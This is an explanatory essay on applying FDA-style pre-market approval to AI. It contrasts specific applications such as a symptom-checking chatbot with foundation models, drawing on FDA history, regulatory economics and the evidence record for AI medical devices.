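# FDA-style regulation of AI: applications, foundation models and the alternative from financial regulation

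## The FDA's tools and the layers of the AI supply chain

FDA-style regulation of AI would require a company to test an AI system before release, and a public agency would decide from the results whether the system may go on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and the riskiest medical devices this way. With AI, it is less obvious what the agency would be approving. A chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and tells them whether to see a doctor has a specific purpose, so one can imagine a trial of it. But it probably runs on another company's general-purpose language model, which other firms may be using to draft contracts or tutor schoolchildren. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the policy research group AI Now Institute argued that FDA-style approval fits products like the chatbot best and may prove unworkable for the underlying models.

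The idea of an FDA for AI is older than today's chatbots. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, the lawyer Andrew Tutt (2016) proposed a federal agency that could keep especially complex algorithms off the market when they put health and safety at risk, until trials had shown that they were safe and effective. Tutt used self-driving cars as the example. A law-review article of the same title argued that criminal law and suits for damages could not adequately address the problem, and that certain classes of new algorithms should need an agency's approval before anyone could sell or distribute them. Tutt also thought the crises that shaped the FDA resembled those that dangerous algorithms might bring, and hoped that legislators could learn from them without repeating them.

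### How the FDA got its powers

Congress expanded the FDA's powers in steps, with the biggest following scandals. In 1906, after journalists had exposed dangerous ingredients in patent medicines, it banned adulterated and misbranded drugs. Companies still did not have to show the government anything before they started selling. Officials had to prove that a label was false after the product was already on sale, and they often failed. Meadows (2006), in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, a history from the FDA's own magazine, recounts how the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover false promises about a worthless cancer treatment. Congress extended the law to such claims in 1912, but required prosecutors to prove intent to defraud. One jury found for a former shirt salesman who sold a horsetail extract for diabetes, even after the government had produced the death certificates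 of diabetics who took it.

In 1938, a new law shifted the burden of proof to manufacturers by requiring them to file an application showing that a drug was safe before marketing it. The law followed the deaths of 107 people, many of them children, from Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained a poisonous relative of antifreeze. But if the FDA did not act on an application within a set period, the drug was approved automatically.

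Congress closed that gap after the thalidomide disaster. The sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Western Europe. In the United States, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the market. In October 1962 Congress required the FDA's explicit approval for each new drug and made companies report adverse events. It also made them prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, a requirement that has little to do with birth defects. According to Meadows, Senator Estes Kefauver had already been holding hearings on drug prices and the poor evidence for many drugs, and thalidomide gave Congress the occasion to act on them.

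### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A drug company first tests a compound in the laboratory and, traditionally, on animals to learn whether it is too toxic to try on people. Animal tests are a poor guide to how a drug will affect people. According to the FDA, more than 90 percent of the drugs that get through animal studies are never approved, often because human trials show that they are unsafe or do not work. Since 2022 the law has let companies use cell-based tests and computer models instead of animal tests, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *Congress, FDA advance policies to phase out animal testing*.

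Next the company needs permission to test on people. It sends the FDA its early results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trials, and the agency has 30 days to review them. According to *Step 3* of the FDA's public guide to drug development, reviewers rarely block a trial at this point and more often send comments to improve it.

Three phases of trials follow:

- Phase 1 takes 20 to 100 people and several months. Researchers look for the dose that the body tolerates and for immediate side effects.
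- Phase 2 takes up to several hundred patients and as long as two years. It yields more safety data and helps researchers design the next trial, but it is too small to show whether the drug benefits patients.
- Phase 3 takes 300 to 3,000 patients and one to four years. It tests for that benefit, and it is large and long enough to have a chance of catching rare or slow side effects.

About 70 percent of drugs pass the first phase, a third of those pass the second, and 25 to 30 percent of those that remain pass the third. So six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases.

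Each trial needs an end point, an outcome chosen in advance and used to judge whether the drug works. The FDA prefers outcomes that describe how a patient "feels, functions, or survives", according to its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). It also accepts some substitutes that predict such outcomes, such as a shrinking tumour. The company and the agency's staff typically agree on the end point before the trial starts.

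If the results are good, the company files an application with all its data and a proposed label. The agency's reviewers then have 6 to 10 months, according to the FDA's *Step 4*, and its inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. The reviewers must decide whether the drug has the effect stated on its label under the conditions described there, and whether its benefits under those conditions outweigh its risks. A drug with greater risks may need a larger and more certain benefit.

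The FDA has recently been changing how much evidence it expects for drug approval. Its public guide still calls for data from two large controlled trials, but in February 2026 two senior FDA officials announced that one good trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default (Al-Faruque, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, 2026). The June draft guidance describes what may count as confirmatory evidence. It is not binding, but the law firm King & Spalding, in *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026), read it as a move away from the two-trial default that leaves the legal standard unchanged. The example that AI reformers cite is therefore changing, currently towards fewer trials.

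After a drug is approved, the company must keep reporting adverse events. Since 1993, doctors and patients have also been able to report them through MedWatch, the FDA's reporting system. When a serious new risk turns up, the agency usually adds a warning to the label. Sometimes it restricts the drug's use, and in rare cases the drug comes off the market. The AI Now Institute saw a "significant drop" in the agency's ability to act once a product is on sale, because a company has the most reason to cooperate while it still needs approval.

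### Medical devices

Not everything the FDA oversees goes through this process. Congress extended safety and effectiveness rules to new medical devices in 1976, after a Senate inquiry that, according to the FDA, had attributed 10,000 injuries, including 731 deaths, to faulty devices. A pacemaker needs different scrutiny from a tongue depressor, so the agency sorts devices into three classes by risk, as described in its *Regulatory Controls*.

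Class I devices face only general controls, which require the maker to register with the agency, follow good manufacturing practice and report injuries. Class II devices also face special controls, such as performance standards or monitoring after sale. Class III devices, which sustain life or could cause serious harm, need pre-market approval, the device process closest to drug approval. Any type of device that was not sold before 1976 starts in class III automatically.

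Most medical devices do not need full FDA approval. *How is My Medical Device Classified?*, a training presentation for the FDA by Piermatteo, puts 35 percent of devices in class I, 53 percent in class II and 9 percent in class III, while the rest have no class. About 93 percent of class I devices can be sold without first notifying the agency. Small differences in design can change the requirements. A manual stethoscope is in class I and needs no notice, while an electronic one is in class II and does. The FDA's device branch already reviews AI, since some medical software counts as a device.

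### Who controls what in an AI product

Most AI products come from a supply chain in which several companies each do part of the work. Near the start of the chain, a developer trains a foundation model (or base model) on broad data, and other companies can put that model to many uses. The most capable foundation models of their time are called frontier models. An application is a product or service with a defined use. A company that adapts a foundation model or builds an application on it is a downstream developer, and the organisation that puts the application to work is the deployer. Suppose a small health company builds the symptom-checking chatbot and a hospital group buys it to sort patients who ask for an appointment.

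| Layer | Who, in the example | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Data and computing power | Publishers, data vendors, cloud companies | Which text and which chips are available, and at what price |
| Foundation model | A large AI developer | What the model learns from, what it refuses to do, when a new version replaces the old |
| Adaptation | The health company | Any further training on medical conversations, standing instructions, the reference works that the model may consult |
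| Application | The health company | The purpose it claims for the chatbot, the warnings on the screen, the tests before sale |
| Deployment | The hospital group | Which patients meet the chatbot, and whether a nurse checks its advice |
| Subject | The patient | What to type, and whether to follow the advice |

Suppose the chatbot tells someone with chest pain to rest at home. The cause might be a gap in the model's training data, an update the model's developer released last week, a badly written instruction from the health company, or the hospital's decision to save money on the nurse. Nobody in the table sees all of these possible causes. The health company may know little about what went into the model, and the model's developer may never have heard of the hospital. The AI Now Institute called it "a difficult task" to establish where in a system's development a harm arose, and thought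 better documentation would help.

In the drug supply chain, the FDA regulates component suppliers to some extent, but it enforces most intensely at the finished product, where safety and effectiveness are easier to check. Drug companies reach patients through doctors and insurers, who can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug they distrust. In AI, by contrast, dependence tends to run one way, according to the institute, with small companies relying on Google, Amazon and Microsoft, the few companies that own the large cloud services.

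The table's last two rows reflect a distinction that the AI Now Institute stressed throughout, between the "user" of an AI system, which is the organisation that procures it, and the "subject", the person on whom that organisation uses it. In the example, the hospital is the user and the patient is the subject, even though the patient does the typing. (If the patient had bought the chatbot as a phone app, they would be both.) The difference matters because much regulation works by informing the buyer. A thorough data sheet helps the hospital choose between two chatbots, but it does not help a patient who never sees it and has no other way to get an appointment, let alone a job applicant who does not know that an employer's software has scored the application.

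### What the AI Now Institute claimed

The institute's argument began as a meeting. In 2023 it started a project on AI regulation before market entry, and it brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists, journalists and academics to discuss whether AI needs FDA. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a memo of January 2024, lists two dozen participants, among them the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written on how the FDA made companies produce knowledge about drugs. The longer report came out in August of that year and repeated the memo's central passage almost word for word. That passage makes four points:

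1. The FDA's way of working carries over "most directly" to applications, the products with a particular use, because that is where checking safety and effectiveness is most tractable.
2. At the level of the foundation model, similar interventions meet "potentially intractable challenges", such as how to identify all the possible harms in advance by testing.
3. For foundation models, other kinds of regulation may offer a better parallel, such as the way financial regulators treat systemic risk, the danger that failures spread or coincide until a whole system stops working.
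4. At the very least, developers should have to document their foundation models clearly, including the training data, because evaluators of the applications will need that information.

These judgements come from people who know the FDA and the AI industry well, not from experiments or systematic comparisons. According to the memo, the group did not always reach consensus, while according to the report, it neither sought nor reached consensus. The institute did not take a side on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. Many participants answered the original question with "No, at least not in that exact form", and the institute preferred to ask which of the FDA's tools might work at which point in the supply chain.

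The phrase "potentially intractable" leaves open the possibility that someone will solve the problem. The AI Now Institute was doubtful because nobody knows all the ways a general-purpose model will be used, and because its maker seldom makes a specific claim that a regulator could test. Drugs are sold with such claims on their labels, and a chatbot for checking symptoms is sold with one too. The institute still held that the law could require testing, safety processes and documentation at every layer, which is much more than the minimum in its fourth point.

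The report covers finance in much less detail. It mentions finance and emissions monitoring in the same sentence as possible parallels. The only financial tool it describes is scenario planning, in which regulators work through known patterns of crisis before they recur. It does not explain how that would work for a foundation model or who would do it.

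## What approval regulation is and what it needs

Approval regulation is the scholarly term for how the FDA handles drugs. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. The definition combines compulsory testing with a veto that depends on the results, and many regulations have only one of these. For example, the FDA inspects food but does not generally decide whether a new food may go on sale, as Carpenter (2024) pointed out in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft of the same argument.

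The veto can come well before a product is sold, as when the FDA stops a drug before its first human trial. For AI, Mark and Scher consider gates at three points in *Governing AI R&D* (2025): before a developer trains a model, before it publishes the model's weights (the trained parameters), and before it lets customers use the model over the internet. Regulators can also have options besides approval and refusal. Under the "release gate" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), regulators who found the tests of a frontier model unconvincing could ask for more tests, further safeguards or extra training on different data.

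### Neighbouring kinds of regulation

Several other arrangements resemble approval regulation but lack one of its two parts:

- Licensing a firm settles who may do business, and leaves open what they may sell. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 would offer a voluntary licence to organisations that check AI systems, if they are independent of the AI industry and use rigorous methods, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).
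- In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body checks a product against legal requirements before sale. The EU's AI Act demands this for high-risk AI systems. No public agency has to weigh up the results and decide.
- Mandatory disclosure makes a firm report what it found. An executive order of 2023 required developers of certain powerful models to send test results to the US government, but officials could not block a release because of them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
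- With voluntary testing, the firm chooses the tests. In 1937 the maker of Elixir Sulfanilamide had its laboratory check the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell, and then shipped 633 crates, as Salvador (2024) recounts in *Certified Safe*. Nobody tested it for toxicity until doctors reported deaths.
- Liability lets people sue after they have come to harm. Nearly 30,000 people brought claims against the drug company Merck over heart problems that occurred while they were taking its painkiller Vioxx, according to Kapczynski (2018), in *Dangerous Times*.

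Some proposals share only some features of approval regulation. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require licensed private verifiers to assess large frontier developers every six months. This testing would be compulsory, but its timing would not depend on when a model is released. How close the bill comes to approval regulation depends on whether a bad assessment could stop a release.

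### Why the test and the veto belong together

Companies follow the FDA's rules for trials because they cannot sell a drug without the results. After approval, they no longer face that veto. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of a group of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies. Some of those studies may have been slow or difficult, so the lack of a veto may not explain the whole shortfall. But companies would probably have finished more of them if they had needed the results to sell the drugs.

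A regulator with a veto but no tests would have little evidence beyond the company's paperwork and reputation. Most of the cost of drug regulation comes from the trials rather than the agency's own decision, and the agency shapes those trials by deciding what they have to show.

The veto also affects how firms behave between applications. Drug companies make more money from new products than from old ones, partly because patents expire. Even a very profitable company therefore depends on future approvals, and a good reputation with the regulator can make approval more likely and faster. Most formal models leave this out. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) is an exception, and treats approval as a series of decisions by a regulator that learns over time. In AI, the incentive to protect a reputation would probably be strong for a developer that releases several models a year but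 weak for a start-up with a single product.

### Making companies produce knowledge

Kapczynski, building on work by the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg, thinks the FDA's main function is to make companies produce reliable information about drugs and then to check it. In her view, the two usual justifications for the agency's power over drugs miss this function. One is that the FDA protects patients from dangerous medicines, to which critics answer that seriously ill adults should be free to take risks. The other is that it tells buyers which medicines are good, to which critics answer that private organisations could certify drugs just as well.

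The market alone gives companies too little reason to test whether drugs are harmful. A large trial costs millions of dollars, and a company with a patent can recover that money if the results are good, because nobody else may sell the drug. Companies earn much less from bad results. A rival that proves the drug harmful shares the benefit with every other competitor, and the patent holder has a strong incentive not to look for harm. The FDA gives companies a reason to run trials anyway by banning sales until they provide the evidence.

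This also helps explain why doctors in the United States may prescribe an approved drug for uses that the FDA has not approved, while the company may not advertise those uses. Companies can run trials and individual doctors mostly cannot, so the restriction falls on the party that can produce the missing evidence. If the rule were meant only to protect patients, it would be strange to allow prescriptions for unapproved uses, which carry more risk than approved ones.

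The Vioxx case shows both the value of approval regulation and how it can fail. Merck's scientists worried early on that the painkiller might harm the heart, but the FDA approved it even though none of the company's studies for approval was designed to measure that risk. The key evidence came later, when Merck had to run new studies to get approval for a further use and the FDA's oversight pushed it to examine serious heart problems. Liability works better when another rule has already made companies produce such evidence. Before the new studies, people who wanted to sue over Vioxx had little to show a court.

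Checking the evidence is a separate task, and it requires access to unpublished studies. In a comparison Kapczynski describes, 94 percent of published antidepressant studies reported positive results, while the FDA, which had seen all 74 registered studies, counted 51 percent as positive. A private certifier would see mostly the published studies and has no right to demand the rest. Researchers at Cochrane, a respected non-profit that reviews medical evidence, needed four years and a public campaign to get the full data on the flu drug Tamiflu. They then reversed their earlier favourable verdict. The work is also expensive. The FDA office that reviews new drugs has more than 1,000 staff, and one application ran to 417,000 pages.

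The AI Now Institute drew on Kapczynski's argument and considered information production particularly important for AI, because the main companies have reasons to avoid transparency. The imbalance between good and bad news probably exists in AI too, even without drug patents, because a developer gains customers from a high test score and loses them from a documented failure. A law could produce some of the missing information by requiring documentation without giving anyone the power to block a product. But Kapczynski argues that companies produce much more information, including more that is unflattering, when they cannot sell without it.

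### When a regulator should approve

Suppose that a product is either good or bad, and that the regulator cannot be sure which. Approving a good product brings a benefit B. Approving a bad one does harm H. Refusing it leaves things as they are, which counts as zero. Let p be the probability, given the tests so far, that the product is good. (It measures confidence in the product, and not the share of patients whom it helps.) The regulator should approve when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

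pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H / (B + H)

If B is 1 and H is 9, the regulator should approve when p is above 0.90. If H is 99, p has to be above 0.99. This raises the required odds that the product is good from 9:1 to 99:1, so a regulator that began undecided would need evidence eleven times as strong.

The regulator cannot apply this rule when nobody can put a limit on H. With B at 1 and p at 0.99, the regulator should approve if H is below 99 and refuse if it is above. If the worst harm could be 50 or 5 million, the regulator cannot tell whether to approve. More tests that raise p to 0.999 only move the cutoff to 999. Treating H as infinite does not help, because the regulator would then have to refuse every product it was not completely certain about. Carpenter and Ezell warn against this, arguing that being able to imagine the end of the world does not by itself justify the strictest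 possible response. If the benefits are as hard to bound as the harms, the threshold for p could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

A regulator could at least estimate H for the symptom-checking chatbot. The chatbot affects the patients who use it, and its worst common mistake is to send home someone who needs urgent treatment. The regulator would have much less information to estimate H for a foundation model, because nobody can list all its uses.

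Regulators can make two kinds of mistake under this rule, approving a bad product or keeping out a good one. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, give an example of each. An FDA epidemiologist attributed between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths to Vioxx, an approved drug. A critic of the agency estimated that its delay over a beta-blocker, a heart drug, had caused more than 10,000 deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting found the second estimate plausible but knew of no study that had confirmed it. The two mistakes also bring different political pressures, because consumer groups tend to worry about bad approvals and patient groups about delays.

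### How a veto changes the amount of testing

The decision rule takes the evidence as given, but in practice the company pays for the tests, and what it expects from the regulator affects how long it keeps testing. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model this as a game between a company and an evaluator. Both see p rise or fall as test results come in. The company gains from approval whether or not the product is good, and it can give up at any time. It stops testing when p is high enough to win approval or too low for more tests to be worth the money.

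If the firm may apply only once and the evaluator cannot ask for more tests, the firm stops as soon as p reaches H / (B + H), which Henry and Ottaviani call the "myopic cutoff". With B at 1 and H at 9, that is 0.90. An evaluator that can send the firm back for more evidence will require a higher figure, since the evidence is useful and the firm pays for it. If it requires 0.95, approval is further off, so a firm that would have kept testing a doubtful product until p fell to 0.30 might give up at 0.40. (All the figures in this example except 0.90 are invented.) With this stronger veto, firms test promising products more and doubtful ones less. Fewer bad products reach the market, but firms also abandon more good ones.

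The evaluator can improve on this by committing in advance to a standard slightly lower than the one it would later be tempted to insist on. Firms then keep testing longer after bad news, and both sides are better off. The FDA does something similar when it agrees on an end point before a trial starts. A regulator of foundation models would find this harder, because it would have to say beforehand which results were good enough. Salvador, who favours approval regulation for frontier models, counts writing these requirements among the five major challenges of that approach.

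A strong veto is not always best in this model. If tests cost nothing and delay did no harm, an evaluator that committed to a standard would make no mistakes. Once testing becomes expensive enough or delay harmful enough, society does better with the weaker arrangement, in which the evaluator can refuse but cannot demand more evidence. Applying this result to AI requires care because the model assumes that the test results are public, that the possible harm is known, and that it falls on the people the evaluator represents. Harm to outsiders would strengthen the case for a veto.

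Carpenter and Ting model a firm that knows more than the regulator from the start. The firm can run up to two public experiments before it submits or withdraws its product, and the regulator has a higher standard than the firm. The threat of a veto deters firms from submitting the worst products. The regulator can therefore find acceptable products in a group that would be unacceptable on average, but it cannot reliably screen out those that fall just short.

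Their data on the US drug industry suggest that much of the sorting happens before the FDA decides anything. Of 16,723 drugs with reliable records of clinical development, companies had submitted only 2,789 to the agency. They had abandoned the others or left their status unresolved, no doubt sometimes for commercial reasons. The model also predicts that bad approvals are more likely for large firms after short testing and for small firms after long testing. Approval records supported the more surprising part of this prediction, that larger firms' products lead to fewer errors under some conditions, but the evidence is observational.

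### What has to be in place

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make approval regulation suit drugs and the drug industry, and ask how well frontier AI meets them. The table below gives rough grades for each condition. It also applies the conditions to a chatbot, although Carpenter and Ezell do not grade applications.

| Condition | Drug | Symptom-checking chatbot | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
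| Identifiable product | Good: the molecule stays the same | Fair: it has a version and a purpose, but the model beneath it may change | Poor: many parties can modify it |
| Identifiable firms | Good: a sponsor files the application | Good: a known company sells it | Good for now: few companies can afford to train one |
| Tests that measure the risk | Good: known harms and large samples | Fair: doctors can judge its advice | Poor: nobody can list all the harms |
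| Observable testing | Good: researchers register trials and run them in hospitals | Fair: hospitals can host trials, but a company can also test in private | Poor: much of the testing happens inside the company |
| Observable development | Good: secret sales are difficult | Fair: products on sale are visible, a hospital's home-made tool less so | Fair: training needs huge data centres, but a company can use a model internally |
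| Supportive industry and professions | Good: doctors and insurers add checks | Fair: the same people can refuse to use it | Poor: a few large firms, but no comparable professions |

Approval regulation needs an identifiable product partly for statistical reasons. The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. If every customer has altered a foundation model, regulators may learn little about the other versions from a failure in one. Applications have this problem to a lesser degree because the maker chooses a version and a use.

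Carpenter and Ezell use liver damage as an example of testing. Many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have spent decades working out how to measure the damage and estimate its probability, and reviewers know what to check for. For a chatbot that advises patients, testers can count how often it misses an emergency.

A regulator's ability to monitor AI developers' tests depends as much on access as on science. Carpenter and Ezell contrast AI developers with American banks, which report hundreds of indicators to their regulators every quarter. Training is easier to detect than testing because it takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it could notice. Training methods that need less computing power would make training harder to detect and could also let many more firms develop foundation models.

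The chatbot's grades depend on it being a medical product. Software that scores job applicants also has a defined use, but there is no doctor or insurer between it and the applicant, and the employer may not want to know how often it is wrong. Applications therefore vary more in how well they fit approval regulation than the medical example suggests.

A regulator also needs the legal authority to refuse approval. Mark and Scher conclude that the US Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval of AI models. They expect that such a regime could survive a free speech challenge under the First Amendment, but they see a bigger obstacle in the slow procedures that federal agencies must follow to make rules.

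Carpenter and Ezell consider two mismatches the most serious: tests and restrictions are hard to enforce, and, perhaps more important, there are no established measures of catastrophic risk. But they argue that a poor fit today does not prove that approval regulation of AI is impossible. Much of what makes drugs easy to regulate came from regulation itself and from the science that developed alongside it. The modern system took most of a century to develop. Other countries can also catch up. Europe long had weaker drug rules than the United States, but it moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider its rules stricter.

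Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reporting, could help regulators learn what to test and how. They also acknowledge the risk that the most severe harms might occur before regulators have learned this, and might be hard to recover from.

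## Pre-market review of AI applications

The maker of an application usually tells customers what it is for. Medical device regulators call this claimed purpose the intended use, and they can design a test around it. The intended use determines who belongs in a trial, what researchers should compare the product with, and which end point will show whether it works. This is a large part of why the AI Now Institute thought FDA-style review would suit applications best. Companies have already taken more than a thousand AI medical devices through FDA review, so the argument can be checked against that record.

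### From a claim to a trial

Suppose the maker of the symptom-checking chatbot claims that it tells adults who contact a clinic whether they need care the same day. A trial would then enrol adults who contact clinics, and compare the chatbot with the nurse who answers the telephone now. Other applications allow the same exercise:

| Application | People in the trial | Comparison | Possible end points |
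|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that tells adults whether they need care today | Adults who contact a clinic | A nurse on the telephone | Urgent cases told to wait; minor cases told to come in |
| Software that helps radiologists read mammograms | Women who attend breast screening | Radiologists without the software | Cancers found at screening; cancers that appear before the next one |
| Software that ranks job applicants | Applicants for one kind of job | The employer's usual selection | Later performance of those hired; good applicants rejected |

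The chatbot needs both end points, because one that sent everybody to hospital would never miss an emergency but would be useless. The AI Now Institute complained that AI policy has concentrated on risk and paid too little attention to whether systems work, and it wanted regulators to evaluate safety and efficacy together. Safety and efficacy are hard to separate. If an employer buys software that ranks applicants no better than chance, the rejected applicants are harmed even though the software has not obviously malfunctioned.

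Hiring software is harder to test than the medical examples. Doctors will eventually see many of the patients whom a chatbot wrongly reassured, but an employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. Researchers could find out by persuading the employer to hire some low-ranked applicants at random, but few employers would want to do this.

A more general weakness is that the maker states the product's intended use. In Britain, software that only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's counterpart to the FDA for drugs and devices, confirmed this in guidance described in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. A summary that leaves out an allergy could still hurt someone.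 A general-purpose assistant that gives the same advice as the symptom checker may also escape review if its maker claims no medical purpose for it. Defining a product by its intended use makes it testable, but it also gives companies a reason to claim fewer uses than their customers will find for it.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

A Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography shows what good evidence for an application can look like. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read either by radiologists with the help of AI or by two radiologists without it. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

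With AI, radiologists found 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

The trial established this by measuring the software and the radiologist together, in the kind of screening programme where hospitals would use it. Patients depend on both, and a radiologist may ignore a correct warning or trust a wrong one. A test on stored images could not have established the same result, because it would have measured the software alone.

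The number of cancers found at screening is still an imperfect end point, because some of the additional tumours might never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a useful check, because there should be fewer of them if AI finds dangerous tumours earlier. They were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. The results do not show whether fewer women will die. The comparison was also with two radiologists, so the results may not apply to a clinic that normally uses one. Even so, a health service deciding whether to adopt the software can learn far more from these results than from marketing material.

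### Three routes to market and a plan for changes

The FDA does not generally require a trial like this for a medical device. What the maker has to show depends on the route.

Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. It works by comparison with an older product:

1. The maker picks a predicate, a similar device that is already legally on sale.
2. It shows that the new device has the same intended use.
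3. It compares the technology. Differences are acceptable if they do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.
4. It submits evidence that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. For software that reads scans, this is often a test on stored images whose correct diagnosis is known.
5. If the FDA agrees that the two are "substantially equivalent", it clears the device.

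Clearance therefore depends on similarity to the predicate, and nobody has to prove that the predicate helps patients. Small losses in performance can also build up along a chain of predicates. For example, if the first product finds 90 percent of tumours and tests are too small to reveal a drop of two percentage points, a product that finds only 80 percent could be on sale five generations later, even though each version looked as good as the one before.

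The De Novo route is for a new kind of device that poses a low or moderate risk and has no predicate. Such a device falls into class III by default and would otherwise need full approval. The maker proposes a lower class and explains how to control the risks, and the FDA weighs the device's probable benefits against its risks. If the agency agrees, it creates a new device type, and later companies can use the device as a predicate. In 2018, the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, software that family doctors can use to analyze photographs of the retina and that indicates whether a patient with diabetes should see an eye specialist.

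This arrangement can disadvantage the first company, which pays for the original evidence. Its rivals may then enter the market more cheaply by comparing their products with the first company's. The FDA can reduce the rivals' advantage by attaching special controls to the new device type. For retinal software, those controls included clinical performance testing, so later makers also had to test their products even though they used the 510(k) route.

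For full pre-market approval, the class III route, the maker must give reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective for its intended use, usually with clinical trials. Similarity to another product is not enough. Few AI devices have been approved this way.

All three routes were a poor match for software that changes often, since a significant change to a device normally needs a new submission. In December 2022 Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what effect they might have on safety. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. For the chatbot, a plan might allow retraining on recent patient conversations, provided that the new version still catches 97 percent of urgent cases in a fixed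 test and does no worse for any age group. The maker could release a version that passed without asking again. It would need a new submission to offer the chatbot for children, because that would change the intended use. (A supplier that replaces the underlying model raises further problems, since the maker may not have planned the change at all.)

### What the record shows

In a review in *PLOS Digital Health*, Lunde (2026) looked for the evidence behind every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Lunde took the list of devices from the FDA's database and a catalogue kept by the American College of Radiology, then searched for studies of those devices in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of trials, and PubMed, an index of medical papers.

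| What the search found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| An evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the studies that did exist, 62 percent were observational. They tended to have small, homogeneous groups of patients and often left out vulnerable people.

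A search of this kind can miss evidence. A trial may appear only in another country's registry, a paper may describe a product without naming it, and companies send the FDA test results that they never publish. The review also ended too early to include the final results from Sweden. So the figures measure how much evidence an outsider could find, and the true number of trials is probably higher. But even if the search had missed nine out of every ten evaluations of patient outcomes, the real share would still be about 2 percent.

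The total also includes some AI devices that only sharpen an image or measure the volume of an organ. Demanding a trial with deaths as the end point for each of these would be excessive, so a low count among them is not alarming. Still, hospitals are buying many AI devices without knowing whether patients benefit, though the missing evidence doesn't mean that the devices are harmful. Lunde adds that other countries often rely on FDA clearance when deciding which devices to allow, so poorly tested tools can end up in poorer countries where nobody has checked that they suit local patients.

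The 510(k) record does little to show that good trials of AI applications are infeasible, since most of the companies never had to run one. The shortage of good trials fits Kapczynski's account of the FDA, in which companies produce costly evidence when they cannot sell without it. Lunde also attributes it to the reliance on predicates, along with financial incentives and the difficulty of organising trials at several hospitals.

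The lenient 510(k) route arose from a pressure to find shortcuts that any regulator will face when it has to review many fairly cheap products, most of them similar to something already on sale. AI applications fit that description better than drugs do, so a new agency for them would probably face the same pressure and might well end up with its own version of 510(k). The record therefore supports the AI Now Institute on what is feasible, but gives less reason for confidence about what a regulator would actually require. Special controls like those for retinal software look like a sensible middle course, because they let companies keep the shortcut but require new clinical evidence.

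### Provisional permission

Generative AI, which produces text or images, is even harder to review through the device routes because its answers vary. In 2026 MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. The agency had given a handful of generative tools "breakthrough" status, including software that drafts radiology reports from chest X-rays.

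In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how to assess medical devices that use generative AI. According to the law firm Covington (2026), it proposes to judge risk by how strongly a device directs its user or acts by itself, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A tool that calculates a health risk score would rank low on the first criterion, and one that prescribes medicine by itself would rank at the top. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

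The FDA is already trying something like that exchange in a pilot called TEMPO. Official documents describe it as a programme for digital health devices in general, though MedTech Dive reports that it includes devices that use generative AI. Companies may offer devices for certain chronic conditions to patients in a new Medicare payment scheme before the FDA has authorised the devices. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency expects to choose up to about ten US manufacturers in each of four areas of medicine. Their devices must have no potential for serious risk and must be for use alongside treatment that a clinician supervises. In return for not enforcing some of its rules, the agency expects the companies to collect data on how patients fare and eventually to apply for authorisation in the ordinary way.

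By late August 2026 the FDA had picked four companies for the pilot, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. One of them, Limbic, is developing an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety. MedTech Dive notes that another, SonderMind, has an app for depression and anxiety that is unsuitable for people who are suicidal or psychotic. It is debatable whether such products lack the potential for serious risk, because a patient can become suicidal after starting to use one.

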